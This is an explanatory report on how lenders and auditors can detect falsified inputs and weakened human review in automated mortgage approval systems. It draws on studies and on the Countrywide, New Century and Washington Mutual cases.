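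Default records give better evidence of false incomes. Borrowers with higher incomes were less likely to fall behind when their loans had full documentation, as expected, but those who stated higher incomes with little documentation were more likely to fall behind, other things being equal. The pattern was strongest in loans from independent brokers. Among these loans, a one-standard-deviation increase in the unexplained part of income raised the chance of falling behind by 4 percentage points, after adjusting for the larger loans that a higher stated income could secure. That is about half the gap in delinquency rates between brokers' loans with full documentation and those with little.

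Borrowers with little documentation fell behind on their payments more often than others, by roughly 5 to 11 percentage points depending on the sales channel. The information the bank had on file at the time of approval explained almost none of this difference, because these borrowers looked as good on paper as the others.

Some of the unexplained income was probably genuine. Jiang and colleagues think that for loans from the bank's own staff and long-term partners, it mostly reflected ordinary differences between people. Bocian and Ernst, who reviewed an earlier draft, wanted the study to control for local house prices. Doing so could change the size of the effect, but house prices would not easily explain why income predicted default in opposite directions for the two groups.

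An overseer can test, without any outside data, whether a higher stated income predicts fewer defaults among otherwise similar borrowers. If it does not, the firm should stop relying on that input until it has checked a sample. The overseer should also look at files where income was left blank. At this bank, income was missing from 9.4 per cent of the files with little documentation, and a blank on a broker's loan raised the chance of falling behind by 6 percentage points.

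A national comparison supports this. In the Federal Reserve's *The Mortgage Market in 2011*, Robert Avery and co-authors compared incomes on mortgage applications with those that homebuyers gave in household surveys. According to Foote and colleagues, the study found that application incomes in 2005 and 2006 were up to 30 per cent higher than survey incomes in California, Hawaii, Massachusetts, Nevada and New York. The difference was no more than 10 per cent in 2000, 2009 and 2010.

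Part of the rise has an innocent explanation. Lenders often record only as much income as a borrower needs to qualify. When house prices go up, a buyer has to document a second job or a bonus that the lender would once have ignored, so the income on the application rises without any lie. Honest recording can't push that figure above the borrower's true income, although people may also understate their incomes in surveys. Foote and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the pattern was fraud. Together with the evidence from the single bank, the pattern suggests that overstatement became more common during the boom, but 30 per cent is too high a figure for lying alone.

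### Second loans and absent owners

Full documentation did not guarantee accurate data either. *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?* (Griffin and Maturana, 2016) found similar rates of misreporting in loans with full and with little documentation. The study matched about 3.1 million privately securitised loans from 2002–2007 to county property records and to computer estimates of house values. The details below come from a summary for investment professionals with the same title (Strauss, 2016).

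| Misreported fact | Evidence | Share of loans | Increase in likelihood of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second loan on the house | County records show one made the same day | 13.4 per cent of loans that reported none | 97 per cent |
| Borrower living in the house | Tax bills go to another, non-business address | 7.7 per cent of loans marked owner-occupied | 8 per cent |
| Value of the house | Appraisal is more than 5 per cent above the computer estimate | 44.9 per cent | 34 per cent |

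A hidden second loan removes the borrower's own stake in the house. Suppose the buyer from the earlier examples borrows the $10,000 down payment. The system still records a $90,000 loan on a $100,000 house, or 90 per cent of the value, but the buyer owes 100 per cent and has another monthly payment to make.

Interest rates can help show whether lenders knew that loan data were false. Borrowers with an unreported second loan paid about the same rate as those who had disclosed one, which suggests that the lender knew about the second loan and priced it in. In two-thirds of these cases, the same lender had made both loans. Lenders that issued the second loan moments after the first may have told themselves that no second loan existed when they made the first. Investors who falsely claimed they would live in the house paid lower rates than people who disclosed that they were buying a second home,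 so these investors had probably deceived the lender.

About 48 per cent of the loans had at least one of the three problems, but appraisals account for most of that figure. In the Atlanta Fed's *Misrepresentation, or a Failure in Due Diligence?* (2013), a critique of an earlier draft, Paul Willen, with help from Christopher Foote and Kristopher Gerardi, objects that a computer and a human appraiser will often disagree in good faith. Honest disagreement should produce appraisals well below the computer's estimate as well as well above it, so a reviewer can allow for it by counting both.

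Willen also points out that, in the draft's figures, false claims about living in the house rose only from about 11 per cent in 2002 to 13 per cent in 2006, while loan performance collapsed. A steady rate of lying can't by itself explain a sudden rise in defaults. It may not make a scorecard's average estimate wrong either. If borrowers hide second loans as often when lenders use the model as they did when analysts fitted it, the estimate already accounts for the effect. The estimate becomes wrong when lying grows more common or shifts to a new group, so an overseer needs to track the rate over time.

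Some outside records are also more reliable than others. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin, in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, compared loans with credit-bureau files and found that about one in ten had a hidden second loan or a false occupancy claim. But Willen notes that second loans were missing from the credit-bureau files as often as from the loan data, so some of these mismatches must be clerical errors. County records are more reliable because they are legal documents dating from about the day of the loan.

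A firm should check its loan data even when its own money is at risk. Yavas and Zhu (2024), in *Misreporting of second liens in portfolio mortgages and privately securitized mortgages*, found that more than 40 per cent of the second loans behind these two types of mortgage were underreported. Among loans with little documentation, underreporting was less common for securitised loans than for similar loans that lenders had kept.

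Occupancy fraud also remained a concern for lenders after the boom. Frank on Fraud's *Occupancy Fraud In Mortgages Why Its Risky* (2025) cites a Philadelphia Fed analysis of nearly 600,000 mortgages in which about a third of property investors had falsely claimed they would live in the house.

### A random sample against outside records

Banks that bought loans for securitisation hired firms to inspect samples. Strauss reports that these firms typically reviewed only 3 to 10 per cent of the loans in a pool, and that the banks replaced only some of the bad loans the firms found. In one sample disclosed in a congressional inquiry, 28 per cent of loans failed to meet the guidelines.

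Removing the bad loans found in a sample does little for the pool. Suppose a bank checks a random 100 of 2,000 loans and 28 fail. If it removes those 28, it should still expect about 532 bad loans among the 1,900 it did not check. The sample is useful because it estimates the failure rate for the whole pool, so a rate of 28 per cent should lead the bank to check every loan or refuse the whole pool.

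In *Ten Years of Evidence*, a research review, Griffin (2020) goes further and argues that banks knew about such failures and let the loans through anyway. Griffin discloses that he has consulted on mortgage-fraud cases and that a company he owns is suing banks over these securities. However, his account of the waived loans also relies on the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report and on facts that banks accepted in settlements with the Justice Department.

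For a current approval model, a reviewer can draw 300 approved loans at random, including fully documented ones, and get the evidence from someone other than the broker or borrower:

- Income: the employer or the tax authority, with the borrower's consent.
- Debts: a new credit report, and county records from a few weeks after the loan closes.
- Occupancy: the address to which the county sends the tax bill several months later.

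The reviewer should then rerun the system with the verified facts and count how many approvals become refusals, because many false figures don't affect the decision. If 36 of the 300 borrowers overstated their income but only 15 approvals become refusals, about 5 per cent of the firm's approvals depend on false data. At 20,000 loans a year, that is about 1,000 loans, give or take 250.

Lenders can also respond to bad data by tightening their rules. *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality* (Rahman, 2024) describes how Fannie Mae did this with undisclosed limits on debt-to-income ratios above 45 per cent. But such limits also shut out applicants who told the truth.

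### Values just inside a limit

Someone who invents a figure has no reason to exaggerate much more than necessary. False values should therefore cluster just inside the system's limit, and a reviewer can look for that cluster without verifying individual loans.

Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found that significantly more mortgage borrowers reported assets just above round-number thresholds than just below them. Those above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on payments, in a sample where the average delinquency rate was 20 per cent. Where nobody had verified the assets, the difference was more than 40 points. Harmless rounding by honest borrowers would not produce such a large difference in missed payments.

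The same comparison works for a ratio limit. Suppose about 200 approved loans fall in each one-point band between 40 and 44 per cent, and 340 fall between 44 and 45, about 140 more than expected. If loans in the lower bands default at a rate of 4 per cent and those in the top band at 9 per cent, the top band has about 31 defaults. The 200 expected loans should account for eight of these, which leaves 23 among the extra 140, a rate of about 16 per cent.

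A cluster of loans just under the debt-to-income limit does not prove fraud. A borrower just over the limit, at 46 per cent, may pay off a credit card or choose a cheaper house to get under it. A lender that records only as much income as the loan requires will also place honest borrowers just under the limit. Neither practice should sharply raise the default rate, so the reviewer should check defaults among these loans and verify extra files from the group before accusing anyone.

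### Trying again until the system approves

In March 2008 The Oregonian reported on a memo called "Zippy Cheats & Tricks", on how to get risky loans through Zippy, JPMorgan Chase's own automated underwriting system. According to Boing Boing's *Chase caught with hand in the cookie jar* (2008), the memo advised entering all of a borrower's pay as base income and leaving out gifts towards the down payment. If that failed, it advised raising the income by $500 "to see if you can get the findings you want", then doing the same for assets.

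Applied to the borrower who earns $3,500, this takes only two changes. An invented log shows what a reviewer would see:

| Submission | Time | Field changed | Debt-to-income ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | None | 57 per cent | Refuse |
| 2 | 10:04 | Income from $3,500 to $4,000 | 50 per cent | Refuse |
| 3 | 10:05 | Income from $4,000 to $4,500 | 44 per cent | Approve |

If the firm keeps only the last submission, it has an ordinary approval on file and no sign of the other two.

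According to HousingWire's *It's always the weakest link*, a Chase account representative had sent the memo to brokers. Chase fired her, and she said someone else had written it. The bank confirmed that the memo came from Chase but said it was not company policy. The memo shows that at least one person in the business knew the method and passed it on, but we can't tell from it how many loans were approved this way.

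The best evidence on how often loan officers change inputs comes from consumer loans at a large European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) covers 242,011 applications, which loan officers scored 442,255 times. An officer could not overrule a refusal but could change the inputs and score the application again. Bonuses depended on the volume and terms of the loans, not on whether borrowers repaid.

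One of these applications was for €4,000. The officer first entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, and the system rejected the application. The officer then entered debts of €10,000 and an income of €1,950, with which the loan would have been approved. Next, the officer changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer then went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

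The bank rated applicants from 1 (the safest) to 24. Until the end of 2008 it accepted ratings up to 14. Officers scored applications first rated 14 an average of 2.1 times, compared with 3.2 times for those first rated 15. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cutoff to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The jump in repeat scoring moved to the new cutoff, with an average of 1.9 scorings at 11 and 2.8 at 12.

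Many second attempts are honest, since the officer may have mistyped a figure or the customer may have found another payslip. Berg and colleagues therefore checked whether loans scored more often were more likely to default within a year. Among loans that ended up exactly at the old cutoff, 7.1 per cent defaulted if the officer had scored them once or twice, and 12.2 per cent if more often. At the new cutoff, the rates were 7.8 and 10.1 per cent. Further from the cutoff, extra attempts made little difference to defaults. The first rating also predicted default but the later improvement did not, which is hard to explain if officers were mainly correcting mistakes.

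The bank checked a random sample of files for documents such as salary certificates. An officer needed documents to support a higher income but could lower a customer's recorded debts by leaving some out. Reductions in debts and costs were the changes associated with higher default rates. Checking a file only against itself will miss debts that were left out.

The official systems deleted every attempt except the last. One risk-management system had kept them all, but the bank's risk staff had rarely used it. In the published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), Berg and colleagues estimate that the officers' incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

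A firm should store every submission with the time, the user, each field changed and the evidence for the change. It can then take loans with the same final score and compare defaults on those that passed the first time with defaults on those that passed after several attempts. It should look most closely at changes made within minutes, because quick attempts were associated with more defaults at the European bank.

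The log shows nothing unusual when a broker who already knows the limit enters $4,444 on the first attempt, but that entry still adds to the cluster just inside the limit. Berg and colleagues found that loans from officers who had used the scoring system most defaulted more often, and suggest that these officers needed fewer attempts to get the result they wanted.

### Comparing brokers

The earlier test of actual against predicted defaults, run separately for each broker, compares brokers more fairly than raw default rates do. At the bank that Jiang and colleagues studied, loans from independent brokers became delinquent more often than loans from the bank's own staff, by 11 percentage points with full documentation and 14 with little. About three-quarters of the gap came from facts the bank could see, such as lower credit scores and smaller down payments.

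The firm can also compare the results of file checks across brokers. Suppose 12 per cent of all sampled loans have an overstated income. A broker with 50 sampled loans should then have about six, give or take two or three, and 15 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. But if the firm compares 100 brokers, a few honest ones will reach 11 by bad luck, so it should sample more loans from brokers with high counts before it acts. To help decide whose files to pull first, it can look for repeated submissions and loans just inside a limit.

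Differences of this kind persisted after the crisis in commercial property lending. A study of almost 40,000 commercial mortgages made between 2013 and 2019, described in The Intercept (2021), found that the property's actual income fell at least 5 per cent short of the underwritten figure on 28 per cent of loans. At some lenders, including UBS, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, the share was above 35 per cent. A building can lose a tenant after an honest forecast, and some lenders may specialise in riskier buildings. To tell whether forecasts were inflated, a reviewer would compare lenders on similar buildings in the same city and year, and check each forecast against the building's income when the loan was made.

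## Keeping human review and pay independent of volume

An approval system can become looser without any change to its scorecard, cutoff or inputs if people stop checking the applications. Suppose the software accepts 1,000 applications, each with an estimated default risk of 3 per cent, but 100 of them contain a wrong figure that hides a true risk of 15 per cent. An underwriter who reads every file catches 60 of those 100, so the lender makes 940 loans and can expect 33 defaults. Without the underwriter, it makes 1,000 loans and can expect 42. Removing the underwriter raises approval volume by 6 per cent and the default rate from 3.5 to 4.2 per cent, and comparing the software's settings before and after would not reveal the change.

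### Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane

Countrywide made this kind of change in August 2007, and a later fraud case made many of its internal records public. Its Full Spectrum Lending division had made subprime loans until that market collapsed, and then had to switch to prime loans that it could sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That September, the division's president, Greg Lumsden, wrote "Time is our enemy" in an email reproduced in the U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellee* (2015).

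The division responded with a faster way of processing loans, called the High Speed Swim Lane, or "Hustle". It expanded the programme in October 2007 and closed it in May 2008. The programme shows how removing human checks works in practice, but it can't have caused the boom because it began after the lending peak.

The programme's principle, as stated in a presentation to regional managers, was "Files Move Forward, Never Backward". Entry-level loan specialists collected the borrower's documents and entered the figures into CLUES, Countrywide's own underwriting system. Loans that CLUES accepted often went ahead without an underwriter. After some training, the specialists could sign off many of the remaining conditions themselves. The division also merged the job of releasing the money with that of the compliance specialist.

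Countrywide had been funding CLUES approvals without further review since 1993. Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer, told staff they were copying methods already proven in the company's prime lending. But this division had recently made subprime loans, and some of its new business still relied on stated income. In December 2007 the division stopped requiring the worksheet that staff had used to judge whether a stated income was reasonable.

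Some branch managers saw the gap and, on their own initiative, reread credit reports, checked titles and recalculated incomes because they worried that the specialists had entered something wrong. An internal summary from December 2007 attributed this to the division's old "subprime culture" and said that staff needed to get comfortable trusting CLUES.

A week later Mairone wrote to staff that "Clues is the underwriter, we should trust it". She named four routine conditions staff might still need to add to a loan, such as flood certification, and said they should rarely need any others. She also told them to protect quality standards, but wanted them to feel less need to "double and triple check" their work.

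That email conflates two of an underwriter's jobs. The first is to judge how risky a borrower is, given the facts. There is a good case for trusting software with that, since human underwriters did poorly in Freddie Mac's early trial. The second is to notice when the facts look wrong. CLUES could not do this for the specialists, because its recommendation depended on the figures they had typed in.

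The same email suspended the pay penalty for poor quality on all loans funded by the end of the year. Mairone presented this as relief for people learning new roles. The trial judge, Jed Rakoff, wrote in his *Memorandum Order* (2015) that she also removed further quality checkpoints, set more aggressive funding targets, approved funding contests and made pay depend more on volume. A former Countrywide vice president, quoted in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Bad Hustle*, said specialists "couldn't leave for the night" if they missed their goals.

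### What Countrywide's own reviewers found

| Review | Result |
|---|---|
| Internal quality assurance, pilot | 41 per cent of loans high risk |
| Internal quality assurance, autumn 2007 | Over 80 per cent high risk |
| Correction of the errors behind those ratings | 5 per cent corrected before funding |
| Audit by a separate department after funding, first quarter of 2008 | About 30 per cent of the division's loans severely unsatisfactory |
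| Government experts, for the trial | 42.8 per cent of the programme's loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac materially defective |

These figures measure different things. "High risk" meant that a loan had a serious problem that could make it ineligible for sale if left unfixed. "Severely unsatisfactory" meant that the auditor considered the funded loan ineligible. The 30 per cent figure also includes some loans from outside the programme. None of the figures is a default rate, and a borrower with a missing payslip may well repay.

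The bank argued that the quality assurance reviews caught procedural errors and that only the audits after funding showed loan quality. The argument has some force, because the reviews' 80 per cent figure is far above what the audits found. But Rakoff pointed out that the audit results were also bad. A Freddie Mac employee had testified that underwriting errors affect loan quality, and Mairone had accepted that some of the review findings, such as those on appraisals, were relevant to it.

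The Justice Department also alleged that in January 2008 a review before funding found defects in 57 per cent of loans and in nearly 70 per cent of those with stated income, according to National Mortgage Professional's *BofA Busted by Department of Justice for Hustling GSEs*. If so, defects were more common in the loans where a person's judgement about the inputs mattered most.

Mairone pressed for expansion after seeing the 41 per cent figure. According to the judge, she later restricted who received the quality reports and told Edward O'Donnell, the executive who eventually brought the lawsuit, to remove the results from a presentation to senior managers.

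### The missing comparison

The bank's more serious objection was that loans from outside the programme may have been just as bad. Arnold Barnett, a statistician working for the defence, analysed the government's sample and put the defect rate at 43.3 per cent for loans inside the programme and 41.0 per cent for those outside it. The judge excluded this comparison, so the jury never heard it. Bharara, Armand and colleagues defended that decision in their *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (2015), arguing that selling other bad loans is not a defence to a charge of fraud.

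That may be right in law, but an overseer who wants to know what the programme did needs exactly this comparison. Unfortunately, the sample is too small to provide it. Barnett gave a margin of error of 8.3 percentage points for loans inside the programme and at least 16.8 for those outside. The margin for the difference between two independent estimates is:

√(8.3² + 16.8²) ≈ 19 percentage points

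The programme's loans might have been about 16 points better than the others or 21 points worse. The comparison group was also weak, because it seems to have consisted of loans that the government first counted as part of the programme and then removed when it revised its definition. Many of them may therefore have been handled by similar people.

Barnett also criticised the government's experts for stopping after reviewing 343 of the 410 sampled loans that fitted the revised definition. Even if the other 67 had all been sound, a simple count would give a defect rate of about 36 per cent. The true figure could be lower, because the sample gave some loans more weight than others, but it is hard to see how reviewing the remaining loans could have produced a good result.

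The best evidence that the programme itself lowered quality comes from the division's own staff. An internal review identified the programme's practices as the "root cause" of the decline, and employees said the same in emails. They had seen loans from before and after the change, and they wrote before anyone sued. The programme probably let more defective loans through, although nobody can say how many.

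### What the appeal decided

In 2013 a jury found Mairone, Countrywide and Bank of America, which had acquired Countrywide, liable for fraud. The judge later imposed penalties of $1 million on Mairone and $1.27 billion on the companies. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the judgment on 23 May 2016 in *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc*.

The government's case rested on Countrywide's contracts with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, in which Countrywide promised that each loan would be of investment quality on delivery. The appeals court held that knowingly breaking such a promise is a breach of contract, and is fraud only if the company did not intend to keep it when it signed. The government had not tried to prove that. Brandon Garrett, a law professor writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, objects that Countrywide made the promises again with every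 sale, while its managers knew that many of the loans were bad.

The reversal does not mean that the loans were sound. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described the evidence of quality problems as extensive and did not reject any of it. But the court did not independently confirm that evidence, because judges in this kind of appeal must read the record in favour of the side that won at trial. It also did not rule on whether the jury should have heard about the other loans. The case therefore can't support the claim that Countrywide committed fraud, but the internal emails and quality reports are still good evidence of how the programme worked.

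### Do people check less above a threshold?

Countrywide told its staff to trust the software. Economists have also asked whether lenders choose to do less checking once a borrower has passed some threshold. A credit score of 620 is a good place to test this because lenders widely treated it as a dividing line by the 2000s, even though borrowers who score 619 and 621 are almost equally risky.

Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, compared securitised subprime loans just above and just below that score. About twice as many low-documentation loans fell just above it as just below, and those above were 10 to 25 per cent more likely to default, despite the higher scores.

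Careful checking could produce this pattern. Suppose 1,000 people apply on each side of the line, and 100 in each group would default.

| | Just below 620 | Just above 620 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Loans made | 500, after a close look | 1,000, after a quick look |
| Defaults | 40 | 100 |
| Default rate | 8 per cent | 10 per cent |

Keys and colleagues argued that lenders screened borrowers with credit scores above 620 less closely because those loans were easier to sell. Two of their findings support this. Fully documented loans, which probably left less for a loan officer to discover, showed no similar rise in defaults. The gap in defaults also faded in Georgia and New Jersey while strict lending laws made loans there harder to sell, and returned after the states relaxed those laws.

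Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders looked less closely above 620 but offer a different reason. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac advised lenders to take more care with borrowers below that score, and many lenders made it their own cutoff for investigating further. Bubb and Kaufman found that among loans too large for the two companies to buy, lending and defaults also jumped at 620 but the share securitised did not, so easier sales can't readily explain those jumps.

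A lender that keeps all its loans could sensibly use such a rule. In the earlier example, a loan earned $4,000 and a default cost $80,000, so avoiding a default saves $76,000. If a close look costs $380 and catches one in ten future defaulters, it pays for itself only when:

default risk × 0.1 × $76,000 > $380

The lender should therefore investigate applicants whose default risk is above 5 per cent and approve the others without investigation. Defaults will jump at that threshold even though the lender bears every loss. Selling the loans raises the threshold. A lender that bears half of each loss saves $36,000 by avoiding a default, so it should investigate only above a risk of about 11 per cent. One that bears a tenth saves $4,000, so it should investigate only above 95 per cent.

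So the jump at 620 is good evidence that lenders checked less above the line, but weaker evidence that securitisation was the reason. The laws in Georgia and New Jersey suggest that securitisation played some part. An overseer can run the same comparison at whatever threshold decides which applications a person reads. If loans just on the safer side default more often than those just on the other side, human review is catching bad loans, and the firm should be wary of moving the threshold to save money. This test needs many loans. With the numbers in the table, the two-point gap could easily be chance, but with ten times as many loans, the same gap would be unlikely to be chance.

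### Who pays the reviewers, and who can overrule them

Volume pay rewards people for approving loans they have doubts about, and a penalty for poor quality is supposed to offset that reward. Whether it does depends on what happens after an auditor finds a fault. Suppose a specialist earns a bonus b for each funded loan and loses d if an auditor's adverse finding stands. If auditors read a share a of the files, f is the chance that they would fault this one, and managers get a share o of the findings overturned, the specialist's expected gain from funding it is:

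b − a × f × (1 − o) × d

In a hypothetical case, the bonus is $50, the penalty is $500, auditors check one file in five, and an auditor would fault a doubtful loan 60 per cent of the time.

| Arrangement | Expected penalty | Gain from funding the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Every finding stands | $60 | −$10 |
| Managers get 40 per cent of findings overturned | $36 | $14 |
| The firm suspends the penalty | $0 | $50 |

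The 40 per cent figure comes from Countrywide, whose risk staff wrote in February 2008 that the lending divisions had overturned about that share of the severely unsatisfactory ratings for 2007, using documents they should have obtained before closing the loans. The managers of those divisions could also ignore findings they disagreed with when calculating pay. In early 2008, Full Spectrum even created a one-time bonus for rebutting serious findings, as the bank admitted in its answer to the lawsuit.

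Some of the ratings must have been overturned fairly. If a missing payslip turns up and supports the stated income, the loan is probably sound. But the specialist still approved it without the evidence, and the rating should reflect that even if the evidence is found later. The risk staff proposed basing pay on the ratings given before any such corrections and taking away the divisions' power to reject findings. Countrywide's chief risk officer replied that documents obtained afterwards would stop counting as a cure from April, a month before the programme closed.

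A firm should report its rate of faulty loans both before and after repairs. If auditors find faults in 100 of 1,000 loans and the sales side later repairs 40 of them, the rate is 10 per cent before repairs and 6 per cent after. The first rate measures how well people did their work and should determine their pay. The second is a better guide to how many bad loans the firm holds. If senior managers see only the lower figure, they may think that work is improving when the sales side has merely got better at finding documents afterwards.

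Reporting lines matter as well. Lumsden's plan had underwriters report to Mairone, who was responsible for getting loans funded, with only a secondary line to the credit chief. After about a year, the whole group was to report to the head of production. Under either arrangement, an underwriter who stops a loan reduces the loan volume of the person who decides on promotions.

Reviewers should report to someone who has no volume target and who also sets their pay. The firm should not pay them for each fault they find, because that would give them a reason to exaggerate trivial ones. A fixed salary is simpler, and the firm can judge their work by its accuracy. The firm should also check their workload, because even independent reviewers need enough time for each file. If five reviewers handle 200 files in an eight-hour day, they can spend an average of only 12 minutes on each.

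### Reading approved loans blind

Blind re-underwriting tests whether a competent person would have approved the same loans. An experienced underwriter gets the documents without the system's recommendation, the original decision or the name of whoever made it. The firm should mix in some refused applications, because an underwriter who knows that every file was approved will tend to agree. This review can catch bad approvals that checking facts with an employer or the county would miss, such as a loan whose file is accurate but shows that the borrower has just lost a second job.

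Underwriters also disagree with one another, so how often they disagree with the system means little on its own. Suppose two readers independently review the same 100 files and reach different decisions on ten. If a blind reader then rejects 12 per cent of the system's approvals, there is little cause for concern, but a rate of 30 per cent would be worrying.

The Countrywide trial shows why a firm also needs a comparison group. The firm should give the same readers some loans from before the change, or loans of similar estimated risk that went through full human review. If each group has 400 files and the rejection rates are 30 and 40 per cent, the typical error in the difference is about 3.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 10-point gap.

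The strongest version selects loans at random before funding. The firm sends one in 20 accepted applications to an underwriter who can stop the loan, and processes the rest as usual. Because the selection is random, the firm can measure how much the review helps by comparing later defaults in the two groups. If the underwriters stop 6 per cent of the loans they review and the others they reviewed default just as often as the unreviewed loans, the firm has good reason to drop the review. Countrywide could have tested its own underwriters this way before it removed them.

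A reviewer who almost never disagrees with the software may be confirming good decisions or may have stopped reading the files. The firm can find out which by planting faults in test files, such as a payslip whose total for the year doesn't match the monthly pay. If the reviewer finds only five of 20 planted faults, their high rate of agreement on real loans is not good evidence that those loans were sound.

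### Stop rules that sales managers cannot waive

Mairone had a clear warning from the pilot, but nothing obliged her to act on it. A stop rule sets in advance the defect rate that will halt a programme and what happens next. Suppose a firm expects 10 per cent of files to have a serious defect and reviews 100 each week. It should find about ten, with a typical variation of three. It might investigate at 16 and stop at 19, which is three times that variation above ten. A pilot that produced 41, as Countrywide's would have in a sample of that size, would have triggered the stop without further discussion.

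When the rate exceeds the limit, the firm can keep lending but send every accepted loan back to an underwriter until the rate has stayed below the limit for, say, four weeks. This makes the rule easier to keep, because following it slows lending without halting it.

A second rule should cover individual loans. If a review before funding finds a serious defect, the loan should wait until someone corrects it. At Countrywide this rule would have mattered more than the first. If 800 of 1,000 loans are high risk, each because of one error, and staff correct 5 per cent of the errors, 760 loans go ahead with a known problem. More reviews would not have helped, because the reviewers had already found the errors.

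Someone outside sales must own both rules, including the definition of a defect, because the easiest way to get below a limit is to reclassify some defects as minor. At Countrywide, the quality reports went to a steering committee whose members, including Mairone, Lumsden and the division's credit chief, were running the programme. The weekly count should go to the chief risk officer and the board's risk committee without passing through anyone who can edit it. It also has to come from people whose jobs are safe when the count is bad. If a firm dissolves its quality department, as New Century did, nobody is left to trigger the rule.

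## Who could have inspected the systems, and what the rules require now

Before 2008, people in almost every part of the mortgage business had enough access to notice that an approval system's standards were loosening. Most examined only part of the system, and several who found serious problems could not get anyone to act.

| Party | Access and duty | What it examined | What it missed or could not change |
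|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors and quality reviewers | All files; answered to the lender's managers or board | Samples of loans | They often found the problems, but managers could overrule them |
| Board of directors | Any record it asked for; answered to shareholders | Profit, growth and loan sales | Whether borrowers could repay |
| Loan buyers | Data on every loan and files for a sample; protected their own or their investors' money | Whether sampled loans met the guidelines | Bad loans outside the sample |
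| Mortgage insurers | Data on the loans they insured; protected their own money | Eligibility, and files after a default | Loans without mortgage insurance |
| Rating agencies | Loan data from the bank arranging the sale; no duty to check files | Expected losses on each pool | False data, and changes in how lenders chose borrowers |
| Bank supervisors | Nearly everything inside a bank; had to keep banks sound | Controls, capital and samples of loans | Lenders that were not banks, and follow-up on known problems |
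| Regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Both companies' books and systems; had to keep them sound | Accounting, and capital under a stress test | How far default risk had changed since the 1990s |
| Housing department | Data on both companies' loans; set housing goals and reviewed fair lending | Progress towards the goals, and possible discrimination | Default risk |

### New Century

New Century had no federal bank supervisor, so its own staff were the main check on its lending. The Center for Public Integrity (2009) counted at least $75.9 billion of high-interest loans from the company between 2005 and 2007. After it failed, the bankruptcy court had an examiner, Michael Missal, investigate its accounts. The FCIC's *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, draws on his findings:

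- **November and December 2003:** Quality assurance staff audit a sample of loans. They find severe underwriting errors in 25 per cent, including signs of predatory lending and breaches of the law.
- **2004:** The staff present these results in June. Brad Morrice, the chief operating officer and later chief executive, recommends removing them from the statistical tools that track loan performance.
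- **2005:** New Century dissolves the quality assurance department and dismisses its staff. Internal audit, a separate department, conducts nine reviews of loan production and rates it unsatisfactory in seven.
- **December 2006:** Almost 16 per cent of the company's loans are defaulting within three months of origination.

Patrick Flanagan, who ran the lending subsidiary, cut the internal audit budget and complained in a memo that the audit group "tries to dictate business practices instead of audit". Auditors are supposed to report deficient loan files. His objection would have been fair if they had tried to choose the company's cutoff.

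Bad underwriting produces few defaults while house prices are rising, so file reviews then provide the earliest evidence of a problem. Removing the quality results from performance tracking meant that New Century's managers had to wait for borrowers to stop paying before they saw one.

In the earlier example, 40 early defaults among 4,000 loans were enough to justify an immediate investigation. By then, New Century's rate would have produced about 640 among the same number of loans.

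Managers had already "largely rejected or ignored" staff advice to tighten standards in 2004, according to Missal's report, as quoted by National Mortgage News. Directors and senior managers told Missal they judged loan quality by whether Wall Street would buy the loans, the Orange County Business Journal reported. That is a poor measure of default risk because buyers' standards can loosen along with the lender's. It also gives little warning, since buyers may accept nearly every loan until they suddenly stop buying.

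The problem finally appeared in New Century's accounts. The company kept a reserve for the cost of buying back loans it had sold, but based it on loans sold in the latest three months, while older buyback requests accumulated. Suppose buyers return 200 loans from each quarter's sales, each return costs $40,000, and staff take nine months to settle a request. About 600 requests are then outstanding at any time and will cost $24 million, but a reserve based on one quarter covers only $8 million.

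Taj Bindra, who became chief financial officer in November 2006, asked why the reserve was so low. His question led staff to re-examine the method, and on 7 February 2007 the company announced that it would restate its earnings. It stopped taking applications on 8 March and filed for bankruptcy on 2 April. Missal also criticised the board's audit committee and found that the company lacked effective written policies for its accounting estimates (Hamilton, 2008, *Federal Examiner Finds Internal Control and Audit Committee Failures at Mortgage Company*).

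KPMG, New Century's outside auditor, had allowed the company to reduce the reserve. It "strongly disagreed" with Missal's report but gave no detailed rebuttal, according to the Los Angeles Times. Missal wrote with hindsight, and the court had appointed him to look for accounting errors, so his general criticism of the company's culture deserves some caution. The audit ratings and Flanagan's memo are stronger evidence, because people at New Century wrote them before the collapse.

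*The risk of relying on reputational capital* (2009), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, reports that Missal found no change in how New Century went about its business, even though the quality of new subprime loans had been visibly deteriorating for some time. A company that judges loans by whether they will sell can keep doing so while the loans get steadily worse. Comparing this year's procedures with last year's can miss that decline, so an auditor has to compare the loans themselves from year to year.

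### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, the largest US savings bank, had both a federal supervisor and its own fraud investigators. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations used the bank as a case study in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011).

In 2005 the bank's investigators reviewed loans from two high-volume offices in southern California and found fraud in 58 per cent of those from Downey and 83 per cent of those from Montebello. Both offices were already under suspicion, so these rates don't show how common fraud was across the bank. They were still high enough to justify stopping both offices from lending until someone had rechecked their files.

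The bank left the head of the Montebello office in place. In 2007 a mortgage insurer complained about loans from that office, and the bank's supervisor told the bank to investigate. The review, finished in 2008, found false statements or suspected fraud in 62 per cent of the loans it covered.

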